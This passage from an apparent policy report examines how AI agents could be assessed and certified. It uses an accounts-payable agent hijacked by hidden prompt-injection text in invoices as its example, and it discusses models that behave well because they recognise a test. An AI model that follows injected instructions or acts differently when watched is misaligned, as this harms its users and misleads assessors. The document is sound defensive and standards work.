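| The payment gate refuses unapproved accounts | Token formats and test requests |
| The gate runs outside the agent's control | Accepted methods of isolation |
| The system blocks unlisted network traffic | Protocols to test and ways around filters |
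| Records allow an investigator to reconstruct each payment | Required fields, file formats and retention periods |

The standards body would revise the main text through its full procedure, while a smaller expert group might update the annexes every six months. Each annex would have an expiry date, and the outcomes in the main text would remain binding if its replacement was late. The SL5 draft already separates its material in a similar way, leaving the SP 800-53 catalogue unchanged and setting out only what the highest security level adds or alters.

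This arrangement gives considerable power to whoever writes the annexes. A group dominated by vendors could weaken the tests without changing the main text, so it should have to publish its reasons and let buyers object. Updates could also be slow to gain legal recognition, because if a law cites a particular edition of a standard, an updated annex may have no legal effect until the authorities cite the new edition.

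Separating outcomes from details works well for clauses A and B, because "refuse unapproved accounts" would still make sense if a different kind of model ran the agent. It works less well for a model's resistance to prompt injection. That outcome, like ETSI's clause on withstanding attacks, means little without a defined attacker and a pass mark, so the annex would contain almost the whole requirement.

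## How could an assessor check compliance?

An assessor who visits the finance company can gather four kinds of evidence about the accounts-payable agent. They can read the company's documents, inspect the settings of the running system, attack the agent, and examine a mathematical proof about the parts that follow fixed rules.

| Evidence | In the accounts department | What it can establish | What it can miss |
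|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the payment policy and the list of approvers | The company has assigned the duty to someone | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Configuration inspection | Compare the agent's actual permissions with the approved ones | The settings were right that day | A route to the bank that nobody listed, or a later change |
| Adversarial testing | Send hostile invoices | An attack works, or a particular attacker failed | Attacks that the tester did not think of |
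| Proof | Re-run a computer-checked proof about the payment gate | No request can make the gate break the stated rule | A badly chosen rule, or a payment that avoids the gate |

Document review is the cheapest and weakest of these methods. In a draft requirement on AI security, HITRUST, an American certification body, has assessors confirm that the organisation has a "written or undocumented policy" before they look at its procedures. The same draft requires security tests, such as attacks on the AI system, at least once a year. It makes sense to do the cheapest checks first. If the settings show that the agent can edit the supplier register, the company has already failed, and there is no need to test the agent with a thousand hostile invoices.

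### What a clean test supports

If a fraudster sends k hostile invoices and each independently has the same probability p of diverting a payment, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, a fraudster who sends 100 invoices has about a 63% chance of diverting at least one payment.

If n attack attempts all fail, the assessor can estimate an upper limit on the attack success rate, p. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and by convention statisticians reject any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no successes, the assessor can say only that the rate is below about 1%.

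| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 | Clean trials needed to support "below this rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |

One success among the 300 attacks raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The vendor might fix that weakness and rerun the same 300 attacks, but a second run with no successes would add little evidence of security, because the vendor has now adjusted the system to those attacks.

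Chance also affects whether two laboratories agree. Suppose a standard allows no successes in 100 attempts, and the agent's true rate is 1%. Each laboratory has a 37% chance of passing the agent, so they would reach different verdicts 46% of the time even if neither made a mistake. A test of 1,000 attempts that allows 20 successes would almost always pass an agent with a 1% rate and fail one with a 4% rate, although agents near 2% could still pass or fail by chance.

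All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. For example, single strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one kept failing.

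Similar attacks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a tester writes ten invoices and rewords each 30 times, the 300 clean results may be worth little more than ten, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. The same problem affects Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with safeguards, which had no failures in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.23% if every attempt counts as a separate trial, but 2.3% if each scenario counts once.

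Adaptive attackers cause a more serious error, which makes the system look safer than it is. They learn from each failure, so p rises with successive attempts. A clean run against fixed attacks is therefore almost no evidence that a system can resist adaptive ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking defences that had withstood fixed attacks. Running more trials with the same attacks would not fix this.

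A test report should give the result along with the attacker's skill, knowledge of the system, computing budget and number of attempts, and show how success grew with effort. The experts who informed the agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for this kind of testing second for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. Without a specification, a laboratory may report no successful attacks only because it hired weaker attackers than another laboratory did.

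### Checking a rule in code

The payment gate from clause A is ordinary software, so an assessor can check it without estimating how often it fails. Its decision depends on six yes-or-no facts: whether each of the clause's conditions (a) to (c) holds, whether the total is within the agent's limit, whether a named person has approved the payment, and whether the register is online. These facts have 64 combinations, and the gate should accept exactly three. The assessor can test every combination that can occur. Persuasive wording in the email cannot change the gate's decision, because the gate does not use the email's text as input.

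64 tests do not cover every way of writing an account number or every order in which two requests might arrive, but formal verification can. Engineers write the rule as a mathematical statement, such as "for every request and every state of the register, if the gate releases a payment, the receiving account is on the register". Software checks a proof that the code satisfies this statement. The assessor re-runs the proof check, confirms that the statement matches the clause, and compares hashes to check that the company is running the code the proof covers.

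A proof covers only what the engineers included in it. Amazon's engineers, for example, proved properties of a mathematical model of Cedar, a language for writing access rules. They also run the model and the production code on millions of random inputs and compare the answers, because a proof about the model does not automatically hold for the production code. The proof for the payment gate would not show that every payment passes through it, so the assessor still has to inspect the network settings and the bank's list of valid credentials. No one has a comparable proof that a large language model will ignore hostile instructions.

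The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance and formal verification ninth. For agents, formal verification is probably most useful on small components such as the gate, where engineers can state the rule exactly.

Good records also let the assessor check past decisions. The log in the prototype by Joshi and colleagues identifies the policy in force, but it stores only the names of a request's attributes, not their values. An assessor therefore could not re-run every decision to see whether the software applied the policy correctly.

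### Putting the evidence together

None of these checks shows whether the agent is secure enough to use, which is what the finance company cares about. An assurance case is meant to show this through a structured argument that connects a main claim to supporting claims and evidence. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have a history of using them.

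For the accounts-payable agent, the main claim might be "Hidden text in an invoice cannot make the agent pay an account that does not belong to a genuine supplier." Four supporting claims would have to be true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the gate | The bank's list of valid credentials, and failed attempts to pay by another route | A forgotten credential on an old server |
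| The gate refuses accounts that are not on the register | The proof and the test results | A difference between the running code and the code in the proof |
| The agent cannot change the register or the gate | Permission settings, and failed attempts to edit either one | An administrator's password in a file the agent can read |
| Employees add only accounts they have verified | Records of phone calls to a sample of suppliers | A clerk who copies new bank details from an email |

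The fourth claim is the weakest because it depends on busy people. Writing the argument out exposes this weakness and might lead the company to spend more on phone calls rather than on more attacks against the model. None of the four claims depends on the model resisting prompt injection, so the company could replace the model without undermining this argument. A claim that the agent pays only for delivered goods would need a separate case.

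The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and that a careful analysis would have revealed the danger.

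Defenders reply that a checklist can suffer from the same bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. That is reasonable, but it helps only if someone with enough time and authority challenges those claims. As a start, a separate team should try to fill in the last column of the table, and the company should have to answer each entry before it deploys the agent.

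### OpenAI's proposal for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) presented safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a frontier AI system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not cover companies that build products on such systems, such as the vendor of the accounts-payable agent.

OpenAI took up the idea after the incidents of 2026. On 28 September, it proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

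*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's proposal tries to counter confirmation bias. Another member of the team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

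The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a control stops it. He also doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

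It also matters who writes the dissent, because an employee depends on the company in a way that an outside assessor need not. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI responded that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

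By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says OpenAI believes frontier training should be done without live internet access. An assessor could check that condition far more easily than a claim about the model's intentions.

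### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Companies can already buy a certificate for an AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and effects on society. BSI, the UK's national standards body, now offers the certification as well (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

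AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, gives an example similar to the accounts-payable agent. In this example, an agent might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. An auditor examines the settings that authorise each tool, the transaction limits and the records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. The final report lists the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and remaining risk, and the financial institution decides whether to accept that risk.

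Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the client fix them and tests the agent, and then the auditor carries out the full audit. The audit is annual, but the standard requires outside testing of tool calls at least every three months, which is more frequent than the yearly attacks in HITRUST's draft.

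Sensiba, another auditing firm, says that auditors review production code, settings and logs, and that each agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, that would support an attack success rate below about 0.1%. But the tests also cover invented facts, offensive answers and data leaks, so the number of prompts that target payments may be much smaller. The requirement on adversarial testing specifies how often to test but not how many attempts to make or how many may succeed.

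Joshi and colleagues point out that the AIUC-1 standard defines what a vendor has to control, such as unauthorised actions, but not how to control it. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a payment agent could earn a certificate without it.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He finds that the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. A vendor could therefore certify an agent that only reads invoices and then sell a version that also pays them. Buyers should ask exactly which versions and tools the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

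Even a thorough certificate from the vendor cannot show that the finance company has set up the agent safely, because the company might connect a certified agent to a bank credential with no payment limit. AIUC likewise recommends in its submission that financial institutions check each use of an agent in its own environment, and does not regard certification as a guarantee of safety.

### Models that recognise a test

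A model may behave well during an assessment because it detects that it is being tested. For example, an invoice from "Example Supplies Ltd" in an otherwise empty mailbox is easy to identify as a test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often models detect tests and set thresholds that block further progress. This rate is difficult to measure because a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps it took. AIUC therefore recommends that auditors rely on records of what the agent did, including its tool calls and their results, and treat its explanations as unverified.

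A better remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. With the company's consent, the assessor could send hostile invoices to the live mailbox at random times, requesting payment to a bank account that the assessor controls. If the agent resists obvious tests but fails disguised ones, the laboratory results are misleading. The assessor can run only a few disguised tests, perhaps ten a month. Even if none of the 120 attacks in a year succeeded, the results would show only that the attack success rate is below 2.5%, so the company would still need the payment gate.

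### Certificates that go out of date

A vendor could replace the model the day after a quarterly test, and its customers might then rely on the old results for almost three months. AIUC-1 requires vendors to define which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in performance on the vendor's own tests as an example. That threshold could miss a new weakness, because an update may make one kind of injection much easier while barely changing the average score.

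Certifiers could fix this by tying the certificate to a configuration as well as a date, so that it lapses for any part that changes until an assessor rechecks that part. In its submission, AIUC favours this kind of targeted reassessment where the institution can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. AIUC also suggests recording whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If certifiers published that status in a form that software can read, the finance company's payment gate could stop accepting requests when the certificate lapsed.

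This depends on the model developer giving notice of a new version. The developer's contract should also let the vendor keep using the old version while the assessor tests the new one.

### Assessors who depend on their clients

Vendors seeking AIUC-1 certification choose their own auditors, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, because it would lose money when certified agents fail. That incentive is real but weakens if the policies exclude the most expensive losses or if failures take years to appear.

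In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors to confirm that the people who manage an AI system do not control its assessment. A stronger safeguard is to stop clients from choosing their own assessors. Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

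A certification scheme for agents could copy all of these measures. Vendors would pay into a fund, the scheme would assign the assessor, and a second laboratory would repeat a random sample of tests. Attack results vary more than pollution readings, so the second laboratory would need the same attacker specification and a pass mark that allows for random variation.

### Too few testers

Few ordinary auditors have the skills to attack an agent well, and people who do can usually earn more at an AI company. Nobody has published a reliable count of qualified testers. If a law required experts to attack every payment agent before it handled its first invoice, the result would probably be long queues or superficial tests.

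Assessment schemes can have ordinary security auditors check permissions, logs and the payment gate, and reserve experts for the work that needs them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes between assessments that examine how a developer ran its own tests and those that apply independent methods. A review of the vendor's tests may be enough for an agent that only drafts payments, but independent attackers should test one that can send large sums. OpenAI continuously uses teams of its strongest models to attempt breakouts from its training systems, and an assessor could use similar software to find the easier attacks.

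Many companies will also buy the same payment gate or email connector, so one thorough assessment could serve all of them. AIUC supports this pooled assurance, but warns that relying on a few assessors or methods can create "correlated false confidence". If the only laboratory that tests a popular gate misses a flaw, every customer will have a certified gate with that flaw.

Assessment schemes need a way to tell good laboratories from bad ones. Before accrediting a laboratory, a scheme could give it an agent system with 20 hidden flaws and count how many it finds. Repeating the test each year with new flaws would show whether the laboratory is keeping up with attackers, and publishing the scores would give laboratories a reason to train more testers.

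## What do software security standards teach?

Since the 1980s, standards for ordinary software have had to deal with slow assessments, out-of-date certificates and assessors who depend on their clients, with mixed results. Four of these standards resemble what an agent standard might become. The best-known figures on whether a security baseline reduces harm come from a fifth scheme, the UK's Cyber Essentials.

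| Standard | Main dates | What it covers | Why companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, then the Common Criteria | 1983, replaced at the end of the 1990s | Security features of a product and the evidence for them | Government purchasing rules |
| PCI DSS | 2004, with version 4.0 in 2022 | Systems that handle payment-card data | Contracts with banks |
| IEC 62443 | System requirements in 2013, later parts since | Industrial control systems | Mostly customers' contracts |
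| EN 303 645 | UK code in 2018, European Standard in 2020, UK law in 2024 | Consumer connected devices | Law, for a few provisions |
| Cyber Essentials | 2014 | Five basic controls in an organisation | Some public contracts, and customers' demands |

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in August 1983. The department wanted commercial computers that could hold secret files while people without clearance used the same machine. Government evaluators graded products from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (formally verified design). At C2, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system had to label every file and stop secret information from reaching uncleared users, whatever a program did. CaMeL and FIDES apply much the same idea to AI agents.

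The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to start at the C2 level and work up to higher ones. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) explains why most did not. Lipner reviewed the original text and later worked on security at Microsoft. His table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. By then the government had settled for C2, which it required for national security information under the slogan "C2 by '92", and completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994.

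Strictly enforced labels also made a secure email system almost unusable in a military experiment. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee. An agent standard that required strict label tracking everywhere would probably meet the same resistance. Strict tracking has a better chance in a narrow job such as paying invoices, where the company needs only a few exceptions and an assessor can examine each one.

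Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the text meant. An early draft had named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but evaluators gave it only C1 in 1984, reportedly because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. The requirement to control access to "named objects" also caused disputes, because it did not make clear whether a channel between two running programs counted as one. An online forum on such questions collected more than 2,500 entries, including one in which an evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

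The drafts listed real systems as examples of each grade, but the final text left them out. A standard for agents could avoid some of these disputes by including worked examples. An annex might describe three payment gates, state which ones comply and explain why.

### The Common Criteria

Other countries had their own schemes, so vendors had to pay for several evaluations of the same product. The Common Criteria replaced these schemes with one international system at the end of the 1990s. The vendor writes a "security target" that lists its claims and specifies which parts of the product will be evaluated. An accredited laboratory tests those claims, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries recognise the certificates. Products traditionally received a grade called an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL). The US scheme has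 since dropped the grades and tests every product in a category against the same requirements.

Evaluation was expensive and slow. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, quotes a defender of the scheme who said an EAL 2 evaluation took four to six months and cost $100,000 to $170,000, while EAL 4 cost $300,000 or more. A Cisco manager quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) said evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months and products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. In a survey for *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), 10 of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products said the listed versions were not the latest.

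A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, the customer can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. Patel, who used to evaluate products for a commercial laboratory, adds that customers may never reach the certified configuration, because the instructions are often in a separate supplement that administrators don't read. He recommends a command that shows whether the product is in its certified configuration. An agent system could offer the same check for its model version, list of tools and payment limit.

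Officials told GAO that evaluation found flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes on average. But a vendor could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. GAO found that the people running the scheme had never measured its effectiveness, partly because confidentiality agreements kept the laboratories' findings private. Jonathan Shapiro, a leading critic of the scheme, accepted in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation had some benefit but said it was not cost-effective.

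The best measurements came much later, in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which compared about 5,400 certificates with the US national database of software vulnerabilities. *Sec-certs* could match 684 certificates to products in the database, and 362 had at least one recorded vulnerability. Of the vulnerabilities found, 59% became public after certification.

They also tested whether products with higher grades had fewer or milder flaws, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. The correlation between grade and number of flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between grade and average severity was −0.28, so products with higher grades tended to have milder flaws. This does not establish that evaluation made the products safer, because vendors may seek high grades for products they already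 build more carefully, and researchers may examine some kinds of product more closely than others. The analysis also left out smartcards, whose flaws rarely appear in the database.

Certified products often contain other certified products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identifies about a dozen components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. In 2017, researchers found a flaw called ROCA in a cryptographic library used in certified chips. A warning sent to EU governments that June named two affected products but not the chip's maker. Estonia, whose identity cards used the same library in a different chip, did not learn that it was affected until September, shortly before an election with online voting.

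Many agents will similarly share a few models, connectors and payment gates. If every certificate included a machine-readable list of components, a company could check within minutes whether its accounts-payable agent contained a newly broken connector.

### PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the closest precedent for an enforceable private standard. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies introduced it in 2004 and in 2006 set up a council to maintain it. Its 12 groups of requirements cover areas such as network security, access control, logging and testing.

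The card companies enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. They hold each merchant's bank responsible for the merchant's compliance, and the bank requires compliance in its contract with the merchant. A merchant that fails to comply can face charges, higher fees or, in the worst case, lose the ability to accept card payments. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire. Nevada later wrote the standard into state law.

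Compliance often lapses between assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it checked in 2019 were still fully compliant at an interim review, down from 55.4% in 2016. Some companies suffered large breaches soon after passing. The payment processor Heartland passed in 2008, the same year criminals were stealing card data from its network. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began to collect some 40 million card numbers from its tills.

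Defenders of the standard have replied that investigators found no breached company fully compliant at the time of its breach. That is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- Investigators know that an attack succeeded, so they search until they find the failed control. With hundreds of detailed requirements, they will nearly always find one.
- If about 28% of companies are fully compliant at any time and compliance has no effect at all, about 72% of breached companies will still be non-compliant.
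- Companies that keep up their compliance probably also have larger security budgets and better staff, which could reduce breaches by themselves.
- Verizon's figures describe its own clients, who may not resemble other merchants.

A fairer test would examine a random sample of unbreached companies just as thoroughly and compare the two groups. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much fraud PCI DSS has prevented.

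The clearest lesson from PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, is that a standard's scope can encourage safer design. The standard applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, so companies can make compliance cheaper by holding less of it. Many merchants have a specialist company keep the card numbers, and they store only substitute values that are useless to a thief. A standard for AI agents could create a similar incentive by applying its strictest clauses only to software that can reach a payment credential. Vendors would then have a reason to keep the credential in a small payment gate, separate from the model.

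A contract chain could also reach the finance company without new legislation, because the company's bank issues the credential that the agent uses and could refuse to issue one for an agent without a tested gate. The bank would have a weaker motive than the card companies, though, because a business that sends a bank transfer to a fraudster often bears the loss itself, while card networks and their banks bear much of the cost of card fraud.

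### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the control systems that run factories, power stations and water plants. It grew out of work that the International Society of Automation began in 2002. Many industrial controllers were designed for isolated networks and execute any correctly formatted command that reaches them. Replacing them can mean stopping a plant, so engineers protect them with measures outside the controllers themselves.

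They divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. Communication between zones has to go through defined conduits, where a firewall or similar device can restrict it. Each zone then gets a target security level based on the attacker's means:

- Level 1: accidental or casual misuse
- Level 2: deliberate attack with simple means and general skills
- Level 3: sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems
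- Level 4: sophisticated attack with extensive resources

The IEC 62443 series distinguishes between the security level a zone needs, the level its components can support and the level the installed system achieves. An agent standard could use the same distinction, since a company can set up a certified agent badly. The series also gives separate duties to product suppliers, integrators and plant operators.

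The accounts-payable agent divides into zones as follows. The levels are illustrative.

| Zone | Contents | Permitted conduits | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Mailbox, and a model without tools that reads invoices | Email from anyone comes in, and only an order number and an amount go on to planning | 2 |
| Planning | The main model and its software | Queries to records, and payment requests to the gate | 2 |
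| Records | Purchase orders and the supplier register | Read-only access from planning, and changes only from administration | 3 |
| Payment | The gate and the bank credential | Requests from planning, and approved payments to the bank | 3 |
| Administration | Staff accounts that edit the register and the limits | Changes to records and payment, with no connection from intake or planning | 3 |

The conduit between intake and planning matters most. If it carried the full text of an email, a firewall could check the sender and the size but could not detect whether a sentence was an attack. The design in the table uses the map-reduce pattern, so only two numbers pass through. It treats the model like an old industrial controller, which needs protection around it because it may carry out commands from the wrong person.

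Like RAND's levels, these do not cover the split payment, but the zones still help because the agent can reach the credential only through the gate. There is little public evidence on whether IEC 62443 reduces incidents, because plant operators rarely disclose attacks, and even more rarely which parts of the standard they were following. The case for zones therefore rests mainly on engineering logic.

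### From a device code to a law

In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 combinations of factory-set usernames and passwords. The UK government responded in October 2018 with a voluntary code of practice containing 13 guidelines for consumer devices. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

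UK law followed on 29 April 2024, but it covers only three subjects. Manufacturers may not use shared or easily guessed default passwords, must publish a way to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. They can satisfy these duties by meeting the matching provisions of the ETSI standard. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

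An inspector can check all three requirements with a new device and the manufacturer's website. This makes them easy to enforce, but most of the standard remains voluntary. A product could meet all three and still have badly written software.

Some manufacturers changed their practices before the law took effect. In surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, the share of device makers with a public policy on reporting flaws rose from about 10% in 2018 to about 27% in 2022. The surveys covered makers worldwide, so the UK code can explain only part of the increase. It is also much harder to establish whether fewer devices were hacked because of these policies.

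The UK's AI code has taken the same route as far as EN 304 223. If legislators later follow the device precedent, they will select a few provisions that an inspector can check and leave the clause on withstanding attacks voluntary. For agents, the equivalents of the three device rules might be:

- Every customer's agent has its own credentials.
- The vendor publishes a contact for reporting hijacked agents.
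- The vendor states how long it will keep testing the agent against new attacks.

The last rule would be harder to enforce than the equivalent rule for devices. A camera's maker can identify the camera's software by version, but a vendor's agent may depend on a hosted model that another company changes or withdraws.

### What the Cyber Essentials figures can support

Cyber Essentials certifies organisations that have five controls in place: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, access control and protection against malicious software. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that a certifier reviews, and the "Plus" version adds independent technical tests. Both certificates last a year.

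In the speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance than uncertified ones, and concluded that the scheme works. The speech gives no sample size or method. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) quotes an older official figure of 80% fewer claims. The gap between the two figures matters even though CyberSmart sells help with certification.

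The main difficulty is that organisations choose to take part. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. This small minority may well have been more careful than the rest before applying. Certification also often comes with free cyber insurance, so the certified group may include many small organisations that would rarely claim, or that hold different policies from other organisations.

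A 92% reduction means that certified organisations claim at 0.08 times the rate of others. If they would have claimed at half the others' rate even without the certificate, the scheme itself would have reduced their claim rate by 84%, because 0.08 ÷ 0.5 is 0.16. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Claims rate that certified organisations would have had anyway, relative to others | Effect of the scheme if the observed gap is 92% | If it is 80% |
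|---|---|---|
| The same | 92% | 80% |
| Half | 84% | 60% |
| One-fifth | 60% | None |

Prior differences would need to be more than twelvefold to explain all of the 92% figure, which seems unlikely. A fivefold difference would be enough to explain the 80% figure. The scheme probably reduces claims, but these numbers are not enough to estimate reliably by how much.

The government also commissioned an independent study, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). It surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the users, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that these users may have been more security-minded to begin with, or overconfident.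 If the users were right, the certificate made less difference than the insurance figures suggest.

The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities that researchers examined. The study avoids self-selection because it compares the same vulnerabilities with and without the controls. But it measures how many vulnerabilities the controls address when they work, not how often real organisations suffer losses.

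A scheme for agents could produce better evidence from the start. If more companies applied for subsidised assessments than the budget allowed, the scheme could choose among them at random and, after two years, compare the losses of the companies it chose with those of the companies it didn't. Diverted payments are probably rare, so the study would need thousands of companies, or would also have to count blocked attempts and unauthorised actions that caused no loss.

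### Where the analogy breaks

Ordinary software separates code from data more reliably than a language model separates instructions from content, though far from perfectly. In a buffer overflow, data spills past the memory set aside for it and can sometimes run as code. This was the most common weakness in the certified products that Janovsky and colleagues studied, accounting for 892 of 3,114 vulnerabilities. But each overflow comes from a mistake at a particular place in the code, which a programmer can correct.

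Many security standards rely on patches. Cyber Essentials, for instance, requires organisations to install critical updates within 14 days. After an update, a tester can repeat the original attack and confirm that it fails. A developer can retrain a model on a successful prompt injection, but a reworded injection may still work, as Nasr and colleagues showed with a model trained against injections. The retrained model also needs a new assessment.

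A 14-day deadline for agents would therefore have to apply to something the company can definitely change. When a new kind of hostile invoice appears, the company could withdraw a tool, lower the payment limit or add a check to the gate within 14 days, but it could not promise that the model would ignore every such invoice by then.

Patel identifies a related difficulty with testing. A conventional security claim is often a list. If a vendor claims that its product supports 12 encryption methods, an evaluator can try each one and may find that only nine work. A model's learned behaviour has no such list, so it is unclear what a requirement for it should assert or which tests would cover it.

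These differences affect the model much more than the rest of the agent system. The payment gate, credentials, network filter and logs are ordinary software, so standards writers can borrow from all of these precedents when covering them.

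## What do safety-critical standards teach?

Software security standards rarely specify how reliable a protection must be, or how much a second protection adds to the first. Engineers who build boilers, chemical plants and aircraft must specify both, because failures can kill people. Their methods suit the payment gate in the accounts-payable agent far better than they suit the agent's language model.

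### The boiler code

The United States had more than 2,000 boiler explosions between 1880 and 1890, according to JF Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a contractor's short account. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, had a code for testing boilers by 1884, but owners could ignore it. Insurers had more influence. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and could refuse to insure dangerous ones, though owners could avoid this check by going without insurance.

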